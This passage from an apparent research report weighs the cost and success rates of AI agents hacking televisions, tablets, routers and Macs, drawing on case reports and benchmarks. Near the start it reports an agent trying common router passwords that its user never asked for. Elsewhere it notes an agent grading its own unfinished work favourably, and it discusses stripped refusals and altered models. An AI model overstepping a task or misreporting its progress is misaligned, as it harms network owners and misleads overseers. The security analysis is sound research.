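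When Knight later asked the agent to look for new machines on his Wi-Fi, it also tried common passwords on the router, which he had not asked it to do. He notes that the same behaviour on somebody else's network could have got him into serious trouble. The agent did give sensible advice, recommending that he update the old firmware, secure the printer and move smart devices to a guest network, where an intruder who took one over could not reach his computers.

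### A current Mac

Most of these devices were old, badly configured or barely protected. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) covers a much harder target, the latest version of macOS in the summer of 2026 with all of Apple's protections on. Matt Suiche, a security researcher, used Kimi K3, the model that Pardee would use on his tablet about a week later, and gave his agent five days to obtain root access. The agent worked mainly on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running the same system, on a Mac with Apple's M5 Max chip.

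Calif had already used a flaw to break into a Mac and then published a challenge for others to do the same, so the agent did not have to find a flaw itself. The agent confirmed that it could change small parts of the kernel's memory, which is a serious achievement on such a system. But macOS moves its kernel to a different place in memory at each start, and the agent could not find that place reliably enough to complete the attack. It had not gained root access after 43 hours of active work and an estimated 8.82 million tokens.

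Even if Moonshot had charged its $15 rate for output tokens on all the tokens, the bill would have been about $132, somewhat less than Pardee paid for Kimi K3. That holds only if the estimate includes the text the harness resent at each turn. Similar spending on Kimi K3 therefore produced an important part of a successful exploit on a 2021 tablet and an incomplete attack on a current Mac. The tablet's missing fix is an obvious reason for the difference, but Pardee also had two other models to repair Kimi K3's mistakes.

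Suiche left the technical choices to the agent and acted more like a reviewer, for instance telling it to stop repeating a hopeless approach and think again. Calif's specialists, who also used AI, had done better in the spring, even though they had to find the flaws themselves and Suiche's agent was given them. Bruce Dang found the flaws on 25 April 2026, two colleagues joined in, and by 1 May they had a working exploit that gave root access on a real Mac with an M5 chip.

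The comparison suggests that expert direction still made a large difference on a well-defended device. It is imperfect, because the Calif team attacked a slightly older version of macOS and the quiet virtual machine leaked less useful information than a busy real computer would have.

Suiche's agent wrote the post, including the verdict that the remaining distance to root was "real but boring". The agent was judging its own unfinished work, much as with the 85% in the Portal account, so the verdict deserves the same caution. The post announced a second part comparing the attempt with Calif's solution, but Suiche's blog listed none as of 10 September.

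### One engineer and a shelf of devices

All these attempts took on one target, or a few in turn. *0days on a Shoestring* (Geissler, 2026), a talk at the OrangeCon conference on 4 June, describes a larger-scale approach. Peter Geissler, an independent researcher, spent a few months building a partly autonomous system that looks for flaws in networked consumer electronics and writes exploits for them. He argues that anyone can point Claude at a device and ask for zero-days, but that this doesn't scale and will probably give poor results.

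The difficulties Geissler lists are mostly organisational: how one person could attack 20 devices in parallel, keep track of what the agents find, isolate the agents and hold down the cost. *Hacking embedded systems using cheap hardware and LLMs*, from it4sec, summarises the talk and mentions printers, routers, network cameras and electric car chargers. It also describes a laboratory that Geissler can operate remotely, with a 3D-printable rack for small, cheap computers. An AI model helped him design the rack from two short prompts.

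This kind of laboratory could remove much of the manual work that slowed the Portal project, where somebody had to handle the display before every test. Neither the announcement nor the summary gives the number of devices the system broke into or the cost of each success. Geissler is also an experienced specialist who has written exploits for popular software and competed in Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into products for prize money. His system is good evidence that one specialist can now organise work on many devices, but not that the work usually succeeds.

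### The cases side by side

| Target | Access at the start | People's part | Time and money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung TV, 2025 model | The owner could open a web page on it | An experienced author directed the work and corrected errors | A few weekends; cost not stated | Foothold |
| Samsung TV, older model | Foothold and matching source code supplied | Staff built the setup and corrected Codex repeatedly | Not stated | Root |
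| Facebook Portal+, 2018 | Display in the owner's hands | The owner ran the tests, in about 18 hours | 18 days; $15–20 by the owner's account | Foothold; Claude then refused |
| Five peripherals, ages not stated | Four attached to the owner's computer, one on his Wi-Fi | A security engineer set goals and wrote 98 prompts | About 13 hours of model time; cost not stated | Altered firmware on two, knowledge or control of hidden functions on the others |
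| DJI robot vacuum, new | The owner's own credentials | A software engineer directed the work | Not stated | Access to nearly 7,000 vacuums through DJI's servers |
| Home network, mixed ages | Agent on a computer inside the network | A journalist set the tasks | A few days; model access from about the price of a pizza | Misconfiguration, old firmware, one computer entered |
| Current macOS, mainly on a virtual machine | Known flaws supplied | A security researcher commented on the approach | 43 hours; 8.82 million tokens | Limited control of the kernel, no root |
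| Many networked devices, ages not stated | Devices in a remote laboratory | One specialist built the system | A few months; cost not stated | No counts published |

The older Samsung television is the only target in the table on which a model demonstrably obtained root, and it is also where people supplied the most help. Only the Portal's owner gives a total API cost, and that project was not finished. Pardee's tablet remains the best example of a completed attack with a full price, but one example is limited evidence of what $20 or $200 usually buys.

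In these accounts, the attacks that cost little tend to be on weakly defended devices. Schlarp needed little more than an hour of Claude's time for a monitor with hardly any protection, whereas 43 hours were not enough for the Mac. An average of the hours across all the cases would be meaningless, because the next device might resemble either one.

### Why published cases can't give a success rate

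One success is enough to show that an attack is possible under the conditions in which it happened. Phan's report, if accurate, shows that a coding agent can get from a television's browser to root, and Calif published its files so that others can check. Schlarp and hdbreaker also published much of their material. Knight's test is harder to repeat because nobody else has his network, but its findings are ordinary enough to be believable.

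As with Pardee's tablet, these reports can't show how often such attempts work, and selective publication makes the success rate look higher than it is. Suppose that 1,000 owners try to root a device and 100 succeed. If half of the successful owners write about it but only 1% of the others do, the public sees 50 successes and 9 failures. The apparent success rate is then 85%, although the true rate is 10%.

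These numbers are invented, but the same bias appears whenever people who succeed are more likely to publish than people who fail. If they are fifty times as likely to publish, the odds of success among published cases are fifty times the true odds. Nobody knows the real factor for AI-assisted hacking, so nobody can correct for it.

Some unpublished failures come up in online discussions. In the thread that campuscodi opened, one reader says he spent half a day with Codex and found a reliable way to control his own TP-Link router from a program. He already knew the administrator's password, so he was working around an awkward design more than breaking in. Another reader replies that he tried something similar with his router and failed because neither he nor Codex could work out the encryption. He would probably never have mentioned this if the first reader hadn't described his success.

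Failures that become public tend to do so for a special reason. The Portal's owner had a grievance against Claude, which made a better story than an exploit that never quite worked. Suiche's agent was answering a public challenge from Calif, and its post describes dead ends as the part of exploit work that "nobody posts". Companies also have reasons to prefer successes. OpenAI was a partner in the Samsung test and would have been less pleased with a report that its agent had achieved nothing. This doesn't make the Samsung result false, but it affects which results people hear about.

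People also rarely choose their targets at random. hdbreaker looked for a published flaw that matched the television's old browser and found one. Schlarp's selection was less biased because he took whatever was within reach. If only half of all such peripherals were this open, five chosen at random would all be open about 3% of the time (½⁵). His results are therefore some evidence that weak protection is common in peripherals, though the evidence would be stronger if he had listed everything he tried. He mentions, without documenting either, that he also obtained root on a Dell display and control of an Eaton backup power supply, but he doesn't say whether he failed on any device.

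Successes can go unpublished too. Criminals don't normally publish their methods, and a researcher may keep a flaw private until the maker has fixed it. Owners may also worry about legal trouble, which a reader in the same thread warned the man with the TP-Link router about. People could therefore have broken into more devices with AI than the published cases show, even though those cases overstate how often an attempt succeeds.

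Failures also go out of date faster than successes. If Codex obtained root on an old television in April 2026, a later model can presumably do so too. But Kimi K3's failure to obtain root on a Mac in August is little evidence of what a stronger model would do a few months later, or what the same model would have done with better luck. Measuring how often a model succeeds requires choosing the devices and the budget beforehand and counting every run. Geissler's laboratory could in principle supply such numbers for consumer electronics, if he published the result for every device on the shelf.

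## Controlled tests: success rates, cost per success and open-weight models

In controlled tests, researchers let a model try each target several times and count the failures, which published cases tend to leave out. Most of these tests use simulated systems or single programs on a server, so their success rates are only a rough guide to attacks on a television or webcam.

### From a success rate to a price

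If one run costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. The chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* provides figures for both formulas. The two security firms built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident, and hid secret text that only a successful attack would reveal. They tested three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A run cost around $2, and the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs on three of the sites.

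At the lower rate, a success costs $2 / 0.3 = $6.67 on average. Five runs cost $10 and have a 1 − 0.7^5 = 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The same price per run gives very different results at other success rates:

| Success rate per run | Average cost per success | Chance of a success in five runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $3.33 | 99% | 4 ($8) |
| 30% | $6.67 | 83% | 9 ($18) |
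| 5% | $40 | 23% | 59 ($118) |
| 1% | $200 | 5% | 299 ($598) |

At $2 per run, a model that succeeds once in 100 runs would cost an average of $200 per success, which is less than Pardee spent on his tablet, as long as the attacker can keep trying.

The second formula assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of success. On one of the ten sites, every run failed. The login details were in a public code archive elsewhere on the internet, and the agents only attacked the site itself. Fifty more runs would probably have failed too.

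An average success rate can hide such cases. Suppose an attacker targets a set of different devices, and the model succeeds in 60% of runs on half of them but can never break into the rest. The average is still 30%, but five runs per device succeed on only 49% of the devices, not 83%. If the attacker stops working on a device after the first success or the fifth failure, each success costs about $13.44, twice as much as before. Most of that money is spent on devices that the model will never break into, so knowing when to give up helps a great deal.

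### Costs outside the formula

Wiz Research and Irregular put the cost per success, including failed runs, at under $1 for six sites and between $1 and $10 for the other three that the models solved. They say this leaves out the cost of building an agent, adapting it to a target and paying a person to help. Those costs can easily exceed the price of the model. One hour of work at $15, the rate used earlier for Pardee's time, would more than triple the $6.67. Projects that never succeed also add to an attacker's costs, but cost-per-success figures tend to omit them because there is no success to divide by.

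An attacker must also pay to check which findings are real. A real device has no equivalent of the secret text that proved an attack had worked in this test. The testers found that without such proof, agents reported flaws that did not exist and exaggerated minor ones. If checking a finding costs v and a share q of the findings are real, checking adds v/q to the cost of each real one. Even the secret text was not perfect proof, because one agent found it in a database that the testers had left open by mistake and so scored a success without solving the site.

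The testers also told the agents which website to attack. When they instead asked the agents to search the whole domain for flaws, the agents solved fewer sites, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped between parts of the domain and seldom examined a promising lead in depth. An attacker on an unfamiliar home network has a similar problem, because nobody has told the agent which of a dozen devices is vulnerable.

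The firms also tried an agent on a real security incident at a Wiz customer. It worked for about an hour and made about 500 tool calls, but never found how the intruder had got in because it searched only the three directories people had given it to start from. A human investigator searched more widely and found the entry point in about five minutes. The agent's tokens probably cost little, but a person had to notice that it was stuck.

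### Ten attacks on a practice router

*VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) tests something much closer to a household device. Its main target was IoTGoat, router firmware that its makers filled with common security flaws for training. The firmware ran on a virtual machine, and the attacker could reach it over the network but had no physical access.

The system has two agents, both using OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1. One scans the target, looks up its software in a public collection of exploits, and plans the attacks. The other chooses the tools and runs them. The ten attacks included recovering a default password, disabling a network service, and copying personal data from a database.

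The researchers ran each of the ten attacks 20 times. The agents succeeded in 189 of the 200 runs (94.5%), and six of the attacks never failed. On Metasploitable2, another practice machine, the agents succeeded in 58 of 60 runs across three attacks, bringing the total to 247 successes in 260 runs.

The attacks were also fast and cheap. Eight of the ten took less than a minute on average, and the slowest took 139 seconds. The reported averages add up to about 7,800 tokens for all ten attacks. Even at Kimi K3's output price of $15 per million tokens, they would cost about 12 cents in total.

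However, these figures describe the easiest part of breaking into a device. The target was certain to have well-known flaws, and the agents received a list of public exploit scripts that matched its software. Pardee's models spent 38 hours on one tablet, largely because the public exploits for its flaw were written for other devices and needed adapting. In Will Knight's house, where nobody had planted flaws, the agent found outdated firmware, but Knight doesn't report that it used this to take over a device.

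The number of runs can also make the evidence look broader than it is, because the 260 runs cover only 13 attacks, each repeated 20 times. The repeats measure how consistently the agents can carry out the same attack, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. They are weak evidence of whether the agents could hack a different router. For that question, the sample size is closer to 13 than to 260, and the test designers chose all 13 attacks knowing they were possible.

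### Firmware from real routers

Zhang and colleagues used real products, but their agents only read the firmware and did not attack running devices. Their system, FirmHive, examined 49 firmware images from NETGEAR, D-Link, TP-Link and Tenda and produced 1,802 alerts about possible vulnerabilities. The researchers checked a random sample of 200 alerts and confirmed 142, which gives the 71% precision. They judged 42 to be false and left the other 16 unclassified in the published table. If the sample is representative, about 1,280 of the alerts are real.

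FirmHive also rejects some of its own findings, sometimes wrongly. The researchers checked 100 rejected findings, and 26 were real vulnerabilities. An attacker who needs only one flaw can tolerate these misses, but a manufacturer that wants to fix every flaw would have to check the rejected findings too.

An alert counted as confirmed if someone with legitimate access to the device, such as a person on its Wi-Fi with a valid login, could exploit the flaw. Some of the 1,280 may therefore be useless to a stranger, or even to a guest who knows only the Wi-Fi password.

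Each image took an average of 2.3 hours and 17.43 million tokens. The researchers used the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 and give no cost in dollars. Fortune reported that the newer DeepSeek V4 costs $0.87 per million output tokens. At that price, an image would cost at most about $15, or 41 cents per alert and 58 cents per real flaw. The true cost would probably be lower, since agents read far more tokens than they write and input tokens are cheaper.

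Checking the alerts would cost much more than the tokens. If a specialist charges $50 an hour and spends half an hour on each alert, checking adds $25 / 0.71 = $35 per real flaw, about 60 times the token cost. These labour figures are invented, but tokens would become the main expense only if checking actually cost less than about a sixtieth of this estimate.

The study also compares FirmHive with Mango, a conventional analysis program. Mango raised 1,109 alerts, of which 47.9%, or about 530, were real flaws. FirmHive found more than twice as many, in part because Mango looks for two kinds of flaw in compiled programs, while FirmHive also reads scripts and web files.

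Agents with larger budgets found more flaws, but each flaw cost more to find. A single agent with FirmHive's tools used 0.21 million tokens per image and raised 1.1 alerts, while FirmHive used 83 times as many tokens and raised 36.8. The model mattered less than the harness. FirmHive's precision stayed between 68.5% and 73% when it was tested with four different models on ten of the images. All four models are now old, so a current one might do better in the same harness.

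### What $30 to $150 buys on ordinary software

FirmHive did not go on to write exploits. Heelan tested that step in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The agents had to exploit it in six scenarios with different protections and goals. Together they wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

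He ran each agent ten times, with a normal limit of 30 million tokens per run, or about $30 for Opus 4.5. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, or about $50. But he was running four agents in parallel and puts the true cost closer to $150. The larger figure is the better guide for planning a similar project, because nobody knows beforehand which of the four agents will succeed.

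The result is impressive partly because the flaw had no public exploit for the agents to copy. The agents got past the protections by using known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do, rather than by finding a new general way to defeat them.

QuickJS is relevant to consumer devices because attackers often get into televisions through the browser, and running JavaScript is a large part of what a browser does. But Heelan notes that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as large and ten times as complex. His results therefore don't show what it would cost to break into a television's browser, even an old one.

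Heelan argues that exploit writing suits agents because they can search for a solution without human help and check automatically whether it works. A physical device makes both harder, partly because someone may have to restart it by hand. If a good enough simulation of the device exists, running the firmware on that would avoid the problem.

He is "almost certain" that agents using these two models could produce working exploits from the firmware of many routers and network cameras in less than a week. This is a specialist's prediction, not a test result. FirmHive makes it plausible that agents could find the flaws, since it found flaws in this kind of firmware at low cost with weaker models. Showing that they could also write working exploits would require a test in which agents write them and someone tries them on the devices.

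Niels Provos, a veteran security engineer, tested only the search for flaws. In a post for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, he describes a harness in which one agent keeps a journal of the investigation and sends others to examine the source code. Investigating a medium-sized program used about 10 million tokens, which cost $30 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $150 with Claude Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from z.ai, used 27 million tokens on average and cost about as much as Sonnet.

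One of his targets was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found. Provos had added the flawed code to OpenBSD himself in 1998. His harness identified the flaw with Sonnet but could not demonstrate it, and he had to steer Opus by hand to do so. Comparing his $30 or $150 with the roughly $20,000 that Anthropic spent on about a thousand runs would be misleading, because Provos pointed the agents at code he knew to be flawed, while Anthropic was searching for unknown flaws.

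His later results are better evidence of discovery. The harness found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects, including an 18-year-old flaw found with GLM 5.1. In one investigation, a person had to help confirm the finding.

The $30 to $150 covers one investigation, whether or not it finds a vulnerability. Provos doesn't say how many investigations found nothing. If one in five found a serious flaw, each flaw would cost $150 to $750 to find, and an exploit would cost extra. Device makers use a lot of open-source software, so a flaw found this way may also exist in a router or camera. The attacker would still have to find out which products contain the affected version and whether an outsider can reach the flaw.

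### How far open-weight models lag behind

Provos's experience with GLM 5.1 suggests that downloadable models can now do some of this work almost as well as models that people can only rent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the difference more systematically. It uses both short tasks that each test one skill and simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where a model must carry out a whole attack.

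In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the model that caught the fatal bugs in Pardee's exploit, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks. On the ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

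The open-weight models were cheaper, in one case by a very large factor:

| Model | Weights | Range run of 100 million tokens | Average cost per shared task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The last column compares Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, on the tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. The cost per run therefore equals the cost per success on these tasks, but the two can differ greatly on harder ones. At $1.19 a run, DeepSeek's model would still cost less per success than Opus if it succeeded one fiftieth as often, but its low price doesn't help on a task it never solves. All these figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other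 providers, whose charges may differ.

Kimi K3, which did the first 30 hours of work on Pardee's tablet, came out in the same month. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Models earn partial credit for steps towards an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not reach the final step, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

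A model that is weak at writing exploits for a modern browser can still be useful against an old tablet. The Chrome flaws were all recent and in a complex, well-defended program. The tablet's flaw was four years old, and public exploits existed for similar hardware. Even so, two other models had to repair Kimi K3's exploit.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports this reading. The firm found the model particularly good at adapting public exploit techniques to restricted systems and at turning partial access into a complete attack. Hacking Pardee's tablet took roughly the same skills. Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen complete one of its multi-stage scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model of any kind could do so. In the firm's hardest tests, which involve finding vulnerabilities in real products, Kimi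 K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

GLM-5.2 did less well in the same tests. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it did best on self-contained technical tasks and solved three that needed several steps, but it didn't complete any of the multi-stage scenarios.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the strongest US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven out of ten. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, so Kimi K3 could need as many as a billion tokens per success, against about 143 million for a model that succeeds seven times out of ten. This difference can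 cancel much of a cheap model's price advantage.

The range also has no defenders or defensive software, and its designers built in a path to the goal. Most homes have no human defenders either, but a home may not contain a complete path to anything an attacker wants.

Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, compares models on a smaller benchmark of ten simulated break-ins. One target, Camera, sounds like a consumer device. The others have names such as Storefront, Bank and Portal, which suggest websites and business software. A model gets full marks only if it finds and exploits the flaw by itself, with a budget of either 5 million or 25 million tokens. Even a perfect score on Camera would be evidence about only one simulated camera, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what will happen to household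 devices.

Lebovic found DeepSeek V4 Pro weaker than GLM 5.1 overall, but it approached the scenarios differently, so the two models together could do more than either alone. This matters for the cost formulas because repeating a run wastes money if the model has no chance against that target, while a different model may have a reasonable chance. Pardee's tablet may be an example, as he got root only after using three models in turn.

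### Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3

*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Moonshot's open-weight model did about as well as Anthropic's on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. In July, AISI had warned that open-weight models might not match the unusually large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched them by December, at least on these ranges. AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed about the same, and notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

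AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the results for one of the ranges, a simulated small company with patched machines and real-time antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. This is good evidence that both models can complete the attack, but it is almost no evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Neither model completed the hardest range.

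*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives a cost of about $42 per successful run, which may or may not include the cost of failed runs. If it doesn't, and failed runs cost the same, a success rate of three in ten puts the cost per success at about $140 ($42 / 0.3). Faisal also describes the $42 as the price of "a run", which suggests that it excludes failures. Either amount is less than Pardee's $266, but Faisal's figure is for an attack on a simulated network, not on a device.

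Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to make the model less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before it released the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

By that measure the removal worked, but its effect was small compared with the progress between the two versions. If the scores were success rates and each run cost the same, a success would cost about 12% more after the removal (90.5 / 81 = 1.12). AISI ran its tests after the removal, so it was the weakened model that matched Mythos 5. Removing training data may still affect particular skills more than an overall score.

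z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3, the model that finished the work on Pardee's tablet. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned on 14 August that the model was very capable of finding and exploiting flaws, and delayed the release of its weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Pardee started his project the evening before this warning. He used GLM-5.3 through a subscription, so a delay to the download did not stop a customer from renting the model.

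A lag of four to seven months gives the makers of well-maintained software some time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before models with similar abilities can be downloaded. It gives much less protection to owners of devices like Pardee's. Amazon took about twenty months to release a fix that Arm had already written. That is more than twice seven months, so an open-weight model would have had time to catch up before the fix arrived.

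### Refusals as a restraint

Developers also have more control over how people use closed models than open-weight ones. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can train it to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use it, and close their accounts. AISI points out that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor or ban everyone who uses the model, and people who have the weights can often remove its trained refusals. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still turn a customer away, but it has no control over other copies.

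Refusals do have some effect. Claude's refusal ended the Portal project before the device's owner got root access, and Claude also declined to write a complete exploit for one of the flaws that Provos had found. In the experiments by Swinea and colleagues, 13 of the 260 runs failed. Seven of those, less than 3% of all runs, failed because ChatGPT refused. Refusals also stop people with legitimate purposes. These three projects involved, respectively, the user's own device, a flaw that the user wanted to report, and a practice machine.

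The safeguards on the recent open-weight models blocked less. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits as an agent, and UK AISI and CAISI found the same of Kimi K3. In AISI's December tests, an unmodified Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

The US models in the July assessment of Kimi K3 ran with some of their safeguards switched off, as did Mythos 5 in December, so that testers could measure what the models were capable of. Ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards. For a hobbyist or criminal who rents a model for $100, the gap between closed and open-weight models is therefore probably smaller in practice than in the benchmarks, and the open-weight model may be more capable on tasks that the closed model refuses.

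Hardware still limits what people can do with downloaded weights. Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, and when Provos tried a much smaller model, it could not run his workflow. Most people with a small budget will therefore rent even an open-weight model from a company, which can refuse to serve them. Knight's experience suggests that this is a weak barrier, since he easily found a startup that offered an altered GLM-5.3.

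## How much the models depend on published flaws, patches and exploits

Pardee's models could use public exploits for hardware similar to his tablet. For someone with $200 to spend, such exploits may matter as much as the choice of model.

### Six levels of disclosure

| What is already public | What the attacker still has to do |
|---|---|
| A working exploit for a similar device | Adapt it to the target |
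| A technical write-up of the flaw | Write an exploit from the explanation |
| A short CVE description | Find the faulty code and a way to reach it, then write an exploit |
| A patch | Work out from the changed code what was wrong, then write an exploit |
| Source code alone | Find a flaw, then write an exploit |
| Nothing | Find a flaw in compiled programs or by testing the device, then write an exploit |

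The list runs from most help to least, but the order of the CVE description and the patch is debatable, and attackers often have both. A patch contains more information because it shows exactly which code changed, but it takes more skill to read.

A working exploit written for another device can still leave a lot of work to do, as it did with Pardee's tablet and the 2025 Samsung television.

### GPT-4 with and without descriptions

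*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test of how much a published description helps a model exploit a flaw ("one-day" is another name for n-day). It tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 published flaws, mostly in web software. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five tries when it had the CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions. With the description, a GPT-4 run cost $3.52 and succeeded 40% of the time, so each success cost $8.80.

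Without descriptions, the agent had trouble exploiting flaws as well as finding them. It correctly identified five but could exploit only one of those.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, suggested that the agent's ability to search the web explained the result. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long, through links in the official vulnerability entries. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits include.

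This doesn't prove that the agent copied anything, and nobody else can check because Fang and colleagues didn't publish the records of the runs. But an agent with a CVE description can look up write-ups and exploits for that flaw, while an agent without one has no specific flaw to search for. The drop from 87% to 7% therefore reflects the loss of both the description and everything it leads to online.

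Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, withheld the descriptions of the flaws and made sure that the agents didn't look them up. They used a team of agents in which a planner explored the website, a manager assigned the work, and specialists each tried one type of attack. With GPT-4, the team exploited 42% of 14 flaws within five tries, twice as many as a single agent without descriptions. Each run cost $4.39 and 18% of runs succeeded, so each success cost $24.40 on average, 2.8 times as much as in the earlier study.

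A better harness therefore made up for some, but not all, of the missing information. If every flaw had been equally easy, an 18% success rate would have produced at least one success in five tries on 63% of the flaws. The actual figure was 42% because the agents couldn't exploit some flaws. One depended on an address that appeared nowhere on the website, and the agents never found it.

All 14 flaws were already public and had CVE numbers, although the study's title uses the term "zero-day". *AutoPentest* (2025), which discusses an earlier version of the study, notes that the term usually means a flaw unknown to the public. Zhu and colleagues chose flaws published after GPT-4's training data ends, so they were new to the model. The agents received documents about each type of attack, and login details where an attack needed them.

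### What a patch reveals

To fix its customers' software, a company has to send them the corrected version. An attacker can compare it with the old version, see what changed, and work out what was wrong. Until recently, this was slow work for specialists.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models turn patches into exploits. For 18 flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, each model received the change to the source code, the name of the affected component, the severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. For 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, it received the compiled programs from before and after the fix, an automatic comparison of the two, and Microsoft's short public notice. The models had no internet access and three tries at each stage. The researchers counted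 crashes of the old version, which show that the model has located the flaw, separately from exploits.

| Model | Firefox: crash | Firefox: exploit | Windows: crash | Windows: exploit giving full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 15 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in API credits, or about $2,000 each, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Crashing Windows cost much less, roughly $2,200 for all 18 flaws.

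None of these exploits was a complete attack on a stranger's computer. The Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine outside the browser, and in the Windows tests the model could already run programs on the machine, much as Pardee's models could on his tablet. Anthropic also tested its public models with their safeguards switched off and restricted access to Mythos Preview, so an ordinary customer could not have bought these results at the time.

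Because every model in this test had the patch, it can't show how much the patch helped. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, made that comparison using compiled programs, which are closer to what an attacker finds on a television or router than source code is. They ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 on 20 tasks, with and without the patched version:

| | With the patched version | Without it |
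|---|---|---|
| Triggered the known flaw | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Exploited the program | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Average cost per task | $31.42 | $36.59 |
| Average cost per exploit | about $126 | about $366 |

Access to the patched version cut the cost of an exploit by about two-thirds. This estimate is rough because it depends on a difference of three exploits, which could be chance, but the models also triggered the flaw more often when they had the patched version, and that difference was larger.

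A short description added little once the agent had the patched version. On 50 tasks, Codex's exploit rate was 24% without descriptions and 20% with them. The patch also helped unexpectedly in four successful runs, in which Codex rejected the patched flaw as too weak and searched the same program for a better one.

Kimi K3 did much worse. Given patched versions but no descriptions, it exploited none of 100 programs, at an average cost of $38.34 per program. With descriptions, it managed one exploit in 50 tasks. These results make it less likely that the model could have rooted Pardee's tablet, even with help from the two GLM models, if only a patch had been public.

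Codex exploited 20 of the 100 programs in the main test, but the programs lacked some common protections. When the researchers rebuilt those 20 with the protections on, Codex exploited only two. A patch is even less likely to be enough for a model to exploit a well-defended program. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave public models the patches for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The models could routinely cause crashes, but only GPT-5.5 took control of the program's execution, and only for one flaw.

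### A Chrome exploit for $2,283

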